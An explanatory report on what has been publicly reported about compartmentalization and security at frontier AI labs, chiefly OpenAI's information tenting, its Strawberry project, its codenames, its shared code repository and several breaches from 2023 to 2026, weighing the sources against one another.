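# Compartmentalization at frontier AI labs since 2023: what has been publicly reported

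## What compartmentalization means and how a claim about it can be checked

Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing secret information so that each person can reach only the parts they have been given access to. Governments developed it to protect military and intelligence secrets. Since 2023, press reports have described something similar at OpenAI, one of the "frontier labs" that train the most capable AI models. Two other frontier labs, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published partial accounts of how they guard their work. Most details remain private at all three labs, and public sources often use the same word for different measures.

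### Compartments, need-to-know and being read in

The official US definition of compartmentalization, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a "nonhierarchical grouping of information" that controls access more finely than classification levels can alone. Clearance for a high level, such as Top Secret, also makes a person eligible for the levels below it, such as Secret. Compartments restrict access separately from these levels, so two people with the same clearance may each be allowed to know things that the other is not.

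Under the need-to-know rule, people get access to a compartment because a task requires it, not because of their rank or employment. NIST's *need-to-know* entry describes a decision, by someone who already holds the information, that a particular recipient requires a specific item to carry out official duties. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2010), which governs classified information in the US government, a person must have a need to know, a favourable finding of eligibility and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The order lets agencies waive the need-to-know condition for historical researchers, former presidents and some former senior officials.

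A person who is "read in" has been formally admitted to a restricted project and is allowed to discuss it. The nearest government model is the special access program, which the Federation of American Scientists (2013) describes as a classified program with security measures beyond those for ordinary classified information, such as polygraph tests or special eligibility reviews. People admitted to a Department of Defense program sign the *Special Access Program Indoctrination Agreement* (2000), accepting a set of obligations in return for access. Department of Defense policy also applies need-to-know within the program, so signing does not give access to everything in it.

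The reported practice of "information tenting" at OpenAI, which restricts a project to staff who have been read in, resembles this arrangement but is not subject to the same rules, because Executive Order 13526 covers classified information and not a company's own commercial secrets. The order allows officials to create a special access program only where the threat to the information is exceptional and normal criteria will not protect it. Agency heads must review each program every year, and an outside body, the Information Security Oversight Office, has a right of access to it, although an agency head can limit that access to the office's director.

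Much of the vocabulary goes back to the American atomic bomb program. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* traces the first rules to June 1940, when the government's uranium committee became subject to regulations requiring strict compartmentalization, classification of sensitive material and clearances for every employee. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army from 1942, took compartmentalization much further. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed to know and could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Many scientists resented this. In a June 1943 memo, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, sought a compromise between Groves's demands and the free exchange that most of his scientists preferred, as Wellerstein recounts in *Documents from Restricted Data*.

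### What compartmentalization is not

Compartmentalization is most easily confused with ordinary access control, which a Department of Defense glossary defines as limiting the resources of an information system to authorized users, programs or processes. "Access" in that glossary means an opportunity to use a system resource, while Executive Order 13526 defines it much more broadly, as the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge. If a researcher has no permission to open a project's code but a colleague explains the project's main idea over lunch, the researcher has learned the secret even though the login system worked perfectly. Compartmentalization therefore needs a rule about conversation, as well as access control wherever the secret is stored on a computer. Strict logins are only partial evidence that a company has compartments.

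Confidentiality agreements restrict what people may pass on once they have the information. A company could have every employee sign a strict agreement and then share everything with all of them, leaving no internal divisions. This is presumably why the executive order lists the nondisclosure agreement and the need to know as separate conditions.

Limits on publishing restrict what an organization shares with the outside world. In the atomic program, they came before compartmentalization. Refugee physicists proposed voluntary censorship of papers on uranium fission in 1939, and in April 1940, two months before the rules on compartments applied, a committee of the National Research Council began persuading most scientists to withhold such papers. Scientists who withheld papers could still talk to one another. Similarly, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of research questions,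 observes that commercial interests increasingly keep AI companies' technical insights out of print. A lab that has stopped publishing may still share information freely inside, so the lack of papers is weak evidence about what its employees can see.

### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

Frontier labs have two main kinds of secret to protect. One is model weights, the numerical values, learned in training and stored in very large files, that determine how a model behaves. Whoever copies them gets the finished product without paying for the training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version, according to the same agenda.

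An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method, design or training recipe that makes models better or cheaper. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that among these "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He said he was sure that people were trying to steal them, and added that "they may be succeeding".

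The figure deserves some caution because Amodei gave no example and was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage, which gave him a reason to stress the value of what companies could lose. The order of magnitude is still plausible. Earlier in the conversation, he estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of model intelligence by roughly a factor of four each year, and he mentioned models that cost a billion dollars to train. A method that saved a tenth of that cost would be worth $100 million on its first use.

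Because of this difference in size, a model's weights take much longer to send out of a company's network than a note explaining how the model was trained. Suppose a hypothetical company has a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, and a network that sends out at most 10 megabytes a second. The weights occupy 2 terabytes and would take at least 2.3 days to send. At that speed, a 20-kilobyte note would take 2 milliseconds.

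Tightening the limit helps protect the weights but does almost nothing to protect the note. At 10 kilobytes a second, a thousandth of the original rate, sending out the weights would take more than six years, while sending the note would take two seconds. To delay the note by a single day, the company would have to limit the connection to less than a quarter of a byte per second, which would make the network unusable. An employee who remembers the idea could also pass it on without using the network.

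The 2.3 days are not guaranteed for the weights either, since a thief might compress the files or send parts through several channels at once. A rate limit mostly gives a security team time to notice an unusual transfer. This is the reasoning behind egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave a secure environment and which Anthropic says it uses. Such limits protect weights far better than they protect ideas, because the security of an idea depends mainly on who has heard it.

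Compartments still matter for weights, because limiting access reduces the number of people who could copy them or have their credentials stolen. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that training a large model takes many teams and leaves many people with access to its weights. The paper also supports protecting the model's architecture and every stage of training, but describes the finished weights as the likely first target.

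*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the security of algorithmic secrets as probably more neglected than that of model weights, and lists the cost of protecting these secrets among its open questions. A year later, *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden manipulation of AI models, still called the field "significantly underdeveloped". Much of the difficulty is that security slows work down. *AI Integrity* warns that many of the measures it recommends do so enough to discourage companies from adopting them. A rule against discussing methods hinders researchers who solve problems by discussing them, while a cap on outgoing data mostly inconveniences people who want to move large files. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer similarly insisted that weekly scientific colloquia were essential.

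### Four questions about any reported measure

"OpenAI restricts access to its secret projects" could be true in a weak sense or a strong one. It helps to put four questions to each such claim:

- **Existence:** is there such a rule?
- **Coverage:** which people, projects and information does it cover?
- **Enforcement:** does the company apply it?
- **Effect:** does it keep secrets from people who should not have them?

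Evidence that a compartmentalization rule exists does not show that it applies equally to everyone. The Manhattan Project is a useful example because the government has declassified the project's own security history. The project had a written rule from 1940, but its coverage was uneven. The Nuclear Museum describes the openness among senior scientists at Los Alamos as an exception, contained "inside the fence", while everyone else worked under the strict rule.

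The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), citing the official history, reports that from September 1943 agents investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leakage and took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations. Offenders on the project's staff usually received a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. Most of the leaks seem to have been inadvertent. The total is hard to interpret, because a careless workforce and a vigilant security office would both raise it.

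The officials in charge of the Manhattan Project were wrong about how well they had kept its secrets. The project's internal history, written in 1944, recorded the belief that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from reaching foreign spies. In fact, Soviet agents and sympathizers had penetrated the project, as Aftergood relates in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014). The security staff had full access to their own records and no obvious wish to deceive, but those records could not show a theft that nobody had detected. An AI company that reports no known theft of its secrets could likewise have missed one. The Soviet success doesn't prove that compartments were useless, since a more open project might have lost more.

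### Who is speaking, and why

Public evidence about the labs comes from company statements, security standards, court records and press reports that rely on unnamed insiders. The terms on which companies give outside evaluators access add a little more. Each kind of source is more useful for some of the four questions than for others, and the people behind it have their own interests.

An unnamed insider may want to expose a practice, settle a grievance or make a former employer look careless or paranoid, and anonymity makes exaggeration less risky. Insiders are still the most likely source of information on enforcement, because they know whether colleagues followed the rules. They are less reliable on how widely the rules apply, because someone outside a compartment may not know it exists, and someone inside a strict one may assume the whole company works that way.

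A company wants customers, investors and governments to believe its secrets are safe, but it doesn't want to describe its defences to attackers. Its statements therefore tend to be good evidence that a policy exists but poor evidence of how widely it applies.

Standards writers want companies to adopt stricter practices, so they describe what companies ought to do. Readers can use a standard to judge coverage and enforcement, but it is not evidence that any company has met it.

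A company that sues over stolen trade secrets has a legal reason to describe its precautions as thorough. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information counts as a trade secret under American law only if it is not generally known, has economic value because of that, and is subject to reasonable precautions to keep it secret. A company that admitted to lax controls could therefore lose its case. The defendant has the opposite incentive, and may argue that many employees had access. Lawsuits also mostly concern failures, since a company rarely sues over a secret that didn't leak. Court records can therefore document one breach in detail without showing how often the same controls worked.

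Agreement between sources is the strongest evidence when their interests conflict. If a former employee complains that a secrecy restriction made the work harder, and the company's lawyers describe it in court as a reasonable precaution, the restriction probably existed. Two anonymous accounts from the same dispute corroborate each other much less, particularly if both could have come from the same person.

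## Press accounts of information tenting and the Strawberry project at OpenAI

Most of what the public knows about information tenting at OpenAI comes from one Financial Times article, published in July 2025. The article is paywalled, and its claims have spread mainly through summaries in other outlets. Those outlets agree on the main measures but differ on how widely the measures applied, when they began and how OpenAI responded.

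### What insiders told the Financial Times

The longest extract appears in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, a news brief that seems to reproduce the article's opening. The article's sources, "several people close to" OpenAI, described stricter controls on sensitive information and more thorough vetting of staff. The company had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up the work after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a competing model in January 2025. One person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous" and that the company had been "aggressively" expanding its security staff and practices.

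A person described as "close to" a company could be an employee, a former employee, an investor or a contractor. Someone close to the security team probably knew what the team was doing, but may also have wanted it to look effective.

The newspaper also quoted a complaint about tenting. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) attributes it to "one person", McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* to "one person familiar with the policies", and the Romanian newspaper România liberă to an employee. A complaint from an employee would carry more weight, because an employee would have worked under the rule, but neither English account supports that description.

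*OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) reports that tenting covers sensitive algorithms and new products. România liberă dates the system to the summer of 2024, and McKay reports that the wider security changes began that same summer.

Strawberry is the only project these outlets name. OpenAI released it in 2024 as o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before answering. According to România liberă, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the Strawberry team before discussing it, though none of the outlets explains how they checked. McKay describes a rule that only employees cleared for the project could talk about it in communal parts of the office. Both accounts describe limits on conversation, which ordinary access control does not restrict.

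"It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," said the insider quoted by SiliconANGLE, who added that OpenAI later began giving more employees access to only the parts they needed. SiliconANGLE and City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* both report that tenting slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together.

The later change may have made the secrets safer, even though it sounds like a relaxation. Suppose a project has three secrets (its training data, training method and test results), and a different group of ten people needs each one. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the company has to admit all thirty people to the whole project, so each of them learns all three secrets. If it can admit people to one part at a time, only ten people learn each secret, and each person can leak only one secret instead of three. This is closer to how governments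 define need-to-know, where each decision to grant access concerns a specific item.

If OpenAI had instead previously kept most of those thirty people out altogether, giving each of them access to one part would have let their work go ahead but also increased the number of people who could leak something. The insider's remark is consistent with both possibilities.

The evidence that tenting exists is fairly good. Several insiders contributed to the article, one of them complained about the rule, and OpenAI did not deny it in its published reply. It is much less certain how widely OpenAI uses tenting. SiliconANGLE writes that OpenAI now develops its internal projects under the system, which separates teams' code and data as well as their conversations. That is hard to reconcile with other insiders' accounts of a single shared code repository. City AM adds that the system separates even senior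 staff from one another. But Strawberry is the only named example, and no outlet says how many tents there were or how many people were in each.

The complaint is also the best evidence that OpenAI enforced tenting, since people seldom complain about a rule that nobody applies. It is not evidence that tenting protected any secrets, because a rule can slow colleagues down without preventing theft.

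### Fingerprint scanners, offline computers and staff vetting

Other measures in the article restrict access to rooms, computers and jobs. A fingerprint scanner can keep people out of a room but doesn't affect what those inside say after they leave. An offline, or "air-gapped", computer has no connection to outside networks, so data can leave only if someone carries it out.

Deny-by-default egress blocks all outgoing traffic from connected computers except to approved destinations. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* merges this policy with the offline systems, describing computers that stay offline until they receive approval, and says the purpose is to protect model weights. Someone could still send a short note about an algorithmic secret over an approved connection.

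Three of the fuller summaries describe the coverage of these measures as follows:

| Measure | România liberă | McKay | SiliconANGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint scanners | Certain spaces at the San Francisco headquarters | Certain office areas | Sensitive labs |
| Offline systems | Most of OpenAI's proprietary technology | Its most sensitive technology | Portions of its infrastructure |
| Deny-by-default egress | Not mentioned | Any access to external networks | Internal systems |
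| Staff vetting | New and existing employees | Not mentioned | Staff in general |

The accounts of the fingerprint scanners are compatible, since a sensitive lab is one kind of office area, but the accounts of the offline systems conflict, because "most" of a company's technology is a much larger claim than "portions" of its infrastructure.

Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* makes the broadest claim, describing the company's computers in general as cut off from the wider internet. That cannot be literally true, because OpenAI sells access to its models over the internet. The computers that serve customers must be connected, and they need the weights to run the models. The offline part could be anything from a few machines to most of the research network.

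No outlet describes what the vetting involves. City AM and the industry site Design & Reuse mention concern that the focus on Chinese espionage could encourage xenophobia. City AM points out that a large proportion of Silicon Valley's technical workers are of Asian descent.

The article also covered tighter security at data centres and two senior appointments. OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey, the former head of security at the data-analysis company Palantir, as its chief information security officer. It also appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, to its board.

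Appointments of named people are the easiest part of the story to verify, but they reveal little about compartmentalization. They don't show that a security chief designed compartments or that a director asked whether they worked. Nakasone joined the board in 2024, according to Design & Reuse, so DeepSeek's January 2025 model cannot explain his appointment.

The press reports support the existence of all these measures but give only a rough, disputed idea of how widely they apply. The evidence for deny-by-default egress is somewhat firmer because OpenAI has published network rules of its own. The reports contain no evidence about enforcement or effect, since none describes a scanner keeping anyone out, a network rule blocking a transfer or a candidate failing the vetting.

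### How the story changed in retelling

At least a dozen outlets repeated the story in some form. Most credit the Financial Times, and none clearly adds an inside source of its own. McKay refers to "multiple sources close to the company", but he credits the newspaper's report in his opening sentence, so these are presumably its sources. All this coverage therefore counts as one report.

The copies are still useful for checking one another. If several writers summarized the same article and only one included a striking detail, that writer may have misread something.

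Only Wilkins reports "airlocks", which he compares to the ones in industrial cleanrooms. SiliconANGLE, McKay, The Decoder and România liberă all cover the physical security without mentioning them. The report may stem from a confusion with "air-gapped", which refers to computers, not doors. The airlocks should not go on a list of OpenAI's reported measures without better evidence.

*OpenAI Completes Comprehensive Security Overhaul to Shield AI Models*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, says the new system "went live in early July". This contradicts the reported start in summer 2024 and leaves no time for tenting to have been very strict at first and more flexible later. The news came out in early July 2025, and the aggregator probably mistook that for the date of the change. The summary also calls Stuckey the "former Palantir chief", but he had run only Palantir's security.

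City AM reports that OpenAI now develops sensitive projects, including Strawberry, in offline environments. The same sentence describes o1 as the previous year's model, so OpenAI could hardly have still been developing it in July 2025. Other summaries use Strawberry to illustrate the rule about conversation, and describe the offline computers as a separate measure covering proprietary technology. City AM seems to have combined the two. OpenAI may have used offline systems for some of the work on Strawberry, but City AM's sentence is weak evidence of that.

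OpenAI's reply varies most between accounts. City AM quotes a spokesperson as telling the Financial Times that the company was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs" and wanted to lead the industry. The Decoder and Design & Reuse add that OpenAI said the changes were not a response to any particular incident. AI News, however, reports that the company declined to comment publicly. Particle.news reports that a spokesperson "confirmed" that the measures were meant to counter copying by DeepSeek, which is nearly the opposite of what the other outlets report.

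In the quoted words, OpenAI neither confirms nor denies tenting, fingerprint scanners or offline computers. It would have had a chance to say so if it considered the article badly wrong, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence for the article's account. But OpenAI might prefer not to discuss its defences at all, and might not mind if potential thieves overestimated them. In a document about its partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI also mentions its investment in physical security and protection against insider threats only in general terms.

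Some coverage was too cautious. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* refers to "rumors" that foreign companies might be looking to OpenAI for inspiration, whereas OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly copying its models.

### Whether DeepSeek explains the clampdown

OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation, training a model to imitate another by learning from its outputs. DeepSeek had not responded when the article appeared. McKay reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of what he called knowledge theft. McKay thinks the accusation would be very hard to prove, because DeepSeek's finished model is public but its training data and process are not.

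Distillation is an odd reason to introduce tenting. To distill a model, someone sends it a large number of questions and records the answers, which a paying customer can do from anywhere without access to the weights, the training method or the building. Fingerprint scanners, offline computers and a ban on discussing Strawberry in shared office spaces would not prevent this. It would be more effective to look for accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of questions, or to limit how much of a model's reasoning customers can see. OODA Loop's extract mentions that OpenAI added measures against distillation but does not describe them.

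The dates also count against this explanation, because tenting reportedly began about half a year before DeepSeek released its model in January 2025. The release cannot have caused tenting, but it could have made existing plans more urgent by making OpenAI worry about every route through which a competitor might learn its methods. The person close to the security team described roughly this. The spokesperson denied that any particular incident was responsible, which conflicts with this account, but OpenAI had a reason to avoid suggesting that a rival had caught it unprepared.

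Wilkins suggests that a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense and a wave of recruitment by Meta, which had reportedly offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of up to nine figures, were also motives. Recruitment explains tenting much better than distillation does, because employees who leave take what they know with them, and tenting limits how much each of them knows. But Meta's offers and the defence contract both date from mid-2025, so, like DeepSeek's model, they came too late to explain why tenting began.

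Earlier events fit the dates better. Fortune (2024) reports that in April 2023, OpenAI told its employees about a security breach that it did not make public or report to law enforcement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, then sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, allegedly for leaking information to journalists, and said the dismissal was unrelated to the memo. The breach became public in early July 2024, and an article about Strawberry, based on a leaked document, appeared about a week later. US authorities also warned technology start-ups that year about foreign attempts to obtain their data.

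Any of these could have contributed to tenting, and no public source identifies which did. But a rule about whom employees may talk to suggests that OpenAI worried that its own staff would pass on secrets, deliberately or by accident. AI News mentions both internal leaks and foreign espionage as reasons for the measures.

### Codenames from Q* to Astra

The press reported on the project that became Strawberry long before anyone wrote about tenting. It first appeared as Q* (pronounced "Q-star") in Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), published days after the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Two people told Reuters that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. One source said the new model could solve math problems at the level of grade-school students. Reuters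 had not seen the letter and could not verify what the model could do.

The sources disagreed even about whether OpenAI had acknowledged the project. One person said it had, in an internal message to staff. A spokesperson said that in the message, the executive Mira Murati told staff about certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy.

Reuters made the name Strawberry public in July 2024, in *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024). A person familiar with the project said its workings were "a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI". This is the nearest thing to independent support for the Financial Times account, because it came from a different news organization a year earlier and concerned the same project that insiders later used as their example of tenting.

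This support is limited because the same person could have spoken to both organizations, and a secret can be closely held without a formal system for reading people in. A small team that never circulated its notes could have given the same impression.

Reuters had also seen an internal document that described Strawberry's purpose but not how it worked. OpenAI wanted models to plan ahead and browse the web on their own to carry out what it called "deep research". The company was training and testing models for this on a special dataset, whose contents Reuters could not determine.

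Reuters's sources did disclose some technical details, saying that Strawberry involved a special form of post-training, the stage in which a company refines a model after its initial training on large amounts of general data. One source compared it to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method that Stanford researchers developed in 2022, in which a model improves by repeatedly creating its own training data. Competitors would have learned from this which methods to investigate, but Reuters published nothing about the exact training procedure or the computing power involved.

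More people knew what Strawberry could do than knew how it worked. Two people told Reuters that they had seen demonstrations of what OpenAI staff called Q*. OpenAI also demonstrated a project with new reasoning skills at an all-staff meeting that July, although Reuters could not establish whether it was Strawberry.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had shown Strawberry to US national security officials that summer, at about the time when some of its own employees reportedly could not discuss it. A need-to-know rule would allow both, and a demonstration can show what a model does without revealing how the company trained it.

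By that point, Strawberry's name was hardly a secret. Altman had posted a picture of strawberries, which The Information took as a hint about the project. Orion was the codename for OpenAI's next flagship language model. OpenAI was using Strawberry to generate training data for it, according to McKay in *OpenAI Has Demonstrated "Strawberry" AI Capabilities to U.S. National Security Officials*.

More model names emerged in 2025 and 2026. Sun (2025), in *OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google*, reports that Altman told staff in October 2025 about a model called Shallotpeat, which he said would challenge Google's Gemini 3. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later told some colleagues about another model, Garlic, and The Information reported his remarks about a week afterwards. Sun adds that Garlic's initial training, or pretraining, included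 bug fixes OpenAI had made while developing Shallotpeat.

Spud followed in early 2026. Altman told employees in a memo that the company had finished pretraining it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Chief revenue officer Denise Dresser also named Spud in a second internal memo, which set out plans for OpenAI's business with other companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo*. The name was clearly known well beyond the researchers training the model.

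The name Astra was public before the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) used it in August 2026, after OpenAI told the outlet that it was pausing some work because of the system's possible hacking abilities. OpenAI used the name itself in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, and kept it for the finished product. It is unclear whether Astra was ever a secret codename. The model's design was secret, but a headline in The Information about an OpenAI technique in the model "sparking" security concerns suggests that some of it leaked.

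A codename gives people inside a company a short way to refer to a project, and it may also hide the project's purpose from anyone who overhears the name or sees it on a file. It is not evidence of restricted access, because a company can let everyone discuss a codenamed project and can tightly restrict one with an ordinary descriptive name. Of the names reported at OpenAI, only Strawberry comes with an account of a rule about who could talk about it.

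That rule would have made the name difficult to protect. If employees had to ask colleagues whether they were on the Strawberry team, everyone who answered no would have learned that the team existed. The name's appearance in the press therefore does not show that tenting failed. The description of the project's training method is more serious, because a tent should keep that kind of information secret.

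Even then, it is hard to say where the failure occurred. Reuters saw its document in May 2024 and published its article that July, and tenting reportedly began sometime that summer. The leaks may have come before tenting and given OpenAI a reason to tighten its rules. They could also have come from someone who was authorized to know about the project and chose to talk, which compartmentalization cannot prevent.

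The list of leaked names does not show how often secrecy at OpenAI fails, because nobody outside the company knows how many projects have stayed out of the press.

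## Insiders' accounts of open access at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Other insiders have said that staff could easily find secrets at OpenAI. In November 2026, Reuters published an investigation, syndicated by NDTV, based mainly on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that anyone with access to the company's code could also see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. This is hard to reconcile with information tenting, under which staff reportedly could not discuss Strawberry with colleagues outside the project.

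### One repository for most of the code

The five people blamed the monorepo, a single shared repository where OpenAI stored most of its code. The monorepo is on GitHub, a service for storing and collaborating on code. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository. A company can require a particular team to approve changes to one folder, but it cannot hide that folder from people who can read the rest. To close a project to most of its engineers, it has to put the project's code in a different repository.

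OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and some employees worried that a determined person could find crucial information there. Three of Reuters's sources said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the "sandboxes" in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. This complaint is mainly about how outsiders might get in, but it is relevant to compartmentalization because an intruder gains more from a single break-in when there are few internal barriers.

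The monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some attackers, but Reuters points out that AI agents can now sift through that much material. In a hypothetical repository of 10 million lines of code, an engineer reading 500 lines an hour would need 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, to get through it. A hundred agents with the same access, each reading 100 lines a second, would finish in about 17 minutes. A company can therefore become much more exposed as agents improve, even if its access rules stay the same.

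Open access also extended to documents. According to a court filing, an OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 had used an internal AI tool to find documentation about executives visiting Saudi Arabia.

OpenAI disputed parts of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models or the model weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has a strong approach to security under Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer since October 2024. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, called OpenAI one of the most targeted organizations in the world and said it invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and foreign states. She said its recent actions "show that program doing its job".

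The point about weights is the least informative part of this reply, because a company would not normally keep such large files in a code repository and Reuters's sources had not claimed that the weights were there. Training code, however, can reveal algorithmic secrets about how the company trains its models. OpenAI's assurance about "critical details" may cover such code, but the company decides which details are critical. OpenAI also referred only to "much of" its most sensitive work, so some of that work could be in the monorepo.

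One of Reuters's sources agreed with OpenAI that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. This is better evidence than OpenAI's statement alone, because the source was otherwise helping a reporter document the company's weaknesses.

### The 2023 intrusion and the Aschenbrenner memo

The earliest incident behind these complaints dates from early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The New York Times first reported the details on 4 July 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) carries the newspaper's account, which relies on two anonymous people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technologies from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker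 did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI.

The same two people said OpenAI had kept quiet because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI later told Jackson that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024).

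Reuters reported in a 2026 investigation that the hacker took details about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI responded that the hacker had accessed only Slack channels available to the whole company.

Both accounts could be true, although they seem to conflict. If employees had discussed GPT-4's design in channels that everyone at OpenAI could read, the hacker could have learned about it from those channels alone. OpenAI's answer would then make the intrusion sound less serious, but the company would also be conceding that it had shared details of its most important model with its entire staff. Alternatively, the channels may have contained only general remarks about GPT-4, in which case "details" is too strong a word. Nobody has published what the hacker took. The 2024 article's reference to design details favours the first explanation, although some of the same people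 may have spoken to both news organizations.

Either way, the intrusion took place more than a year before tenting reportedly began, so it is no test of whether tenting worked.

Three people told Reuters about a 2023 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". The title was a sarcastic warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He later said that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign agents from stealing key secrets if they got inside.

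The order of events is uncertain. Reuters reports that Aschenbrenner shared the memo with some board members later in 2023, after the hack. OpenAI says, as quoted in Blaze Media's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, that it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined the company. Both can be right if he arrived after the hack and learned about it from colleagues. But Reuters's wording could also mean that he had already written the memo when the hack happened. In that case, either OpenAI has the dates wrong or there was a second incident. If OpenAI is right, he was complaining about the controls that remained after the company had fixed the original problem.

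Aschenbrenner has been in a public dispute with OpenAI since it fired him in 2024, so his later statements warrant some care. This concern applies less to the memo, because he wrote it while he still worked there. OpenAI said it appreciated the concerns he raised as an employee but disagreed with his description of its security.

### Staff cuts, a break-in and a reassignment

In June 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired members of its insider-risk team. Zafar writes in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that the team tries to keep details of OpenAI's software, including model weights, from reaching outsiders. OpenAI confirmed the changes to The Information. About a month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's security staff was expanding.

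Both reports may be accurate, because a company can hire more security engineers while cutting the team that watches for insider threats. The cuts matter more if the monorepo was as open as Reuters's sources described. An employee with permission to read the whole repository can open another team's files without bypassing any technical barrier, so the company can catch misuse only by noticing unusual behaviour. But the cuts alone do not show that OpenAI monitored its staff less, because it may have given that work to other people.

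Hacktron, a security start-up, provided better evidence about the monorepo in July 2026. Its researchers took over OpenAI employees' accounts and used one of them to reach the monorepo, where they submitted one harmless proposed code change as proof. According to Plumb, they did not read OpenAI's source code or test how much further they could go, and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after they first reported the problem.

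Hacktron's researchers spoke under their own names, and OpenAI paid them for the finding. Their report is therefore evidence that the monorepo existed and was in use in mid-2026, and it doesn't rely on anonymous insiders. It also shows that at least one employee's account could open the repository. The researchers could not determine what the repository contained without reading the code.

SiliconANGLE reported that "portions" of OpenAI's infrastructure are offline, while România liberă reported that "most" of its proprietary technology is. The break-in also bears on this disagreement, because the Hacktron researchers reached the monorepo over the internet, and it reportedly held most of OpenAI's code. Unless OpenAI had abandoned its offline systems by then, SiliconANGLE's account is more plausible.

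Mohan Pedhapati, one of the Hacktron researchers, said the hack could have given him full access to employees' Slack messages, although he did not claim to have read them. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) quotes him asking, "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?" Stuckey at first told Hacktron it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI awarded them $6,500.

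The same article, published by the New York Times in September 2026, supports another part of the Reuters account. Some of Reuters's sources said that employees who raised concerns came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. Frenkel and colleagues saw messages in which two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. Written messages are stronger evidence than recollections, but these were about how models were supervised, not what employees could read. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and recognized "a need to move faster" on security.

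Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, publicly made a similar point, writing that leaders in AI "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was describing the whole industry, so his remark does not confirm anything about OpenAI's repositories.

By August 2026, OpenAI seems to have put many more people on security work. One of Reuters's sources said Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Two people said he had recently taken charge of an effort to secure internal systems.

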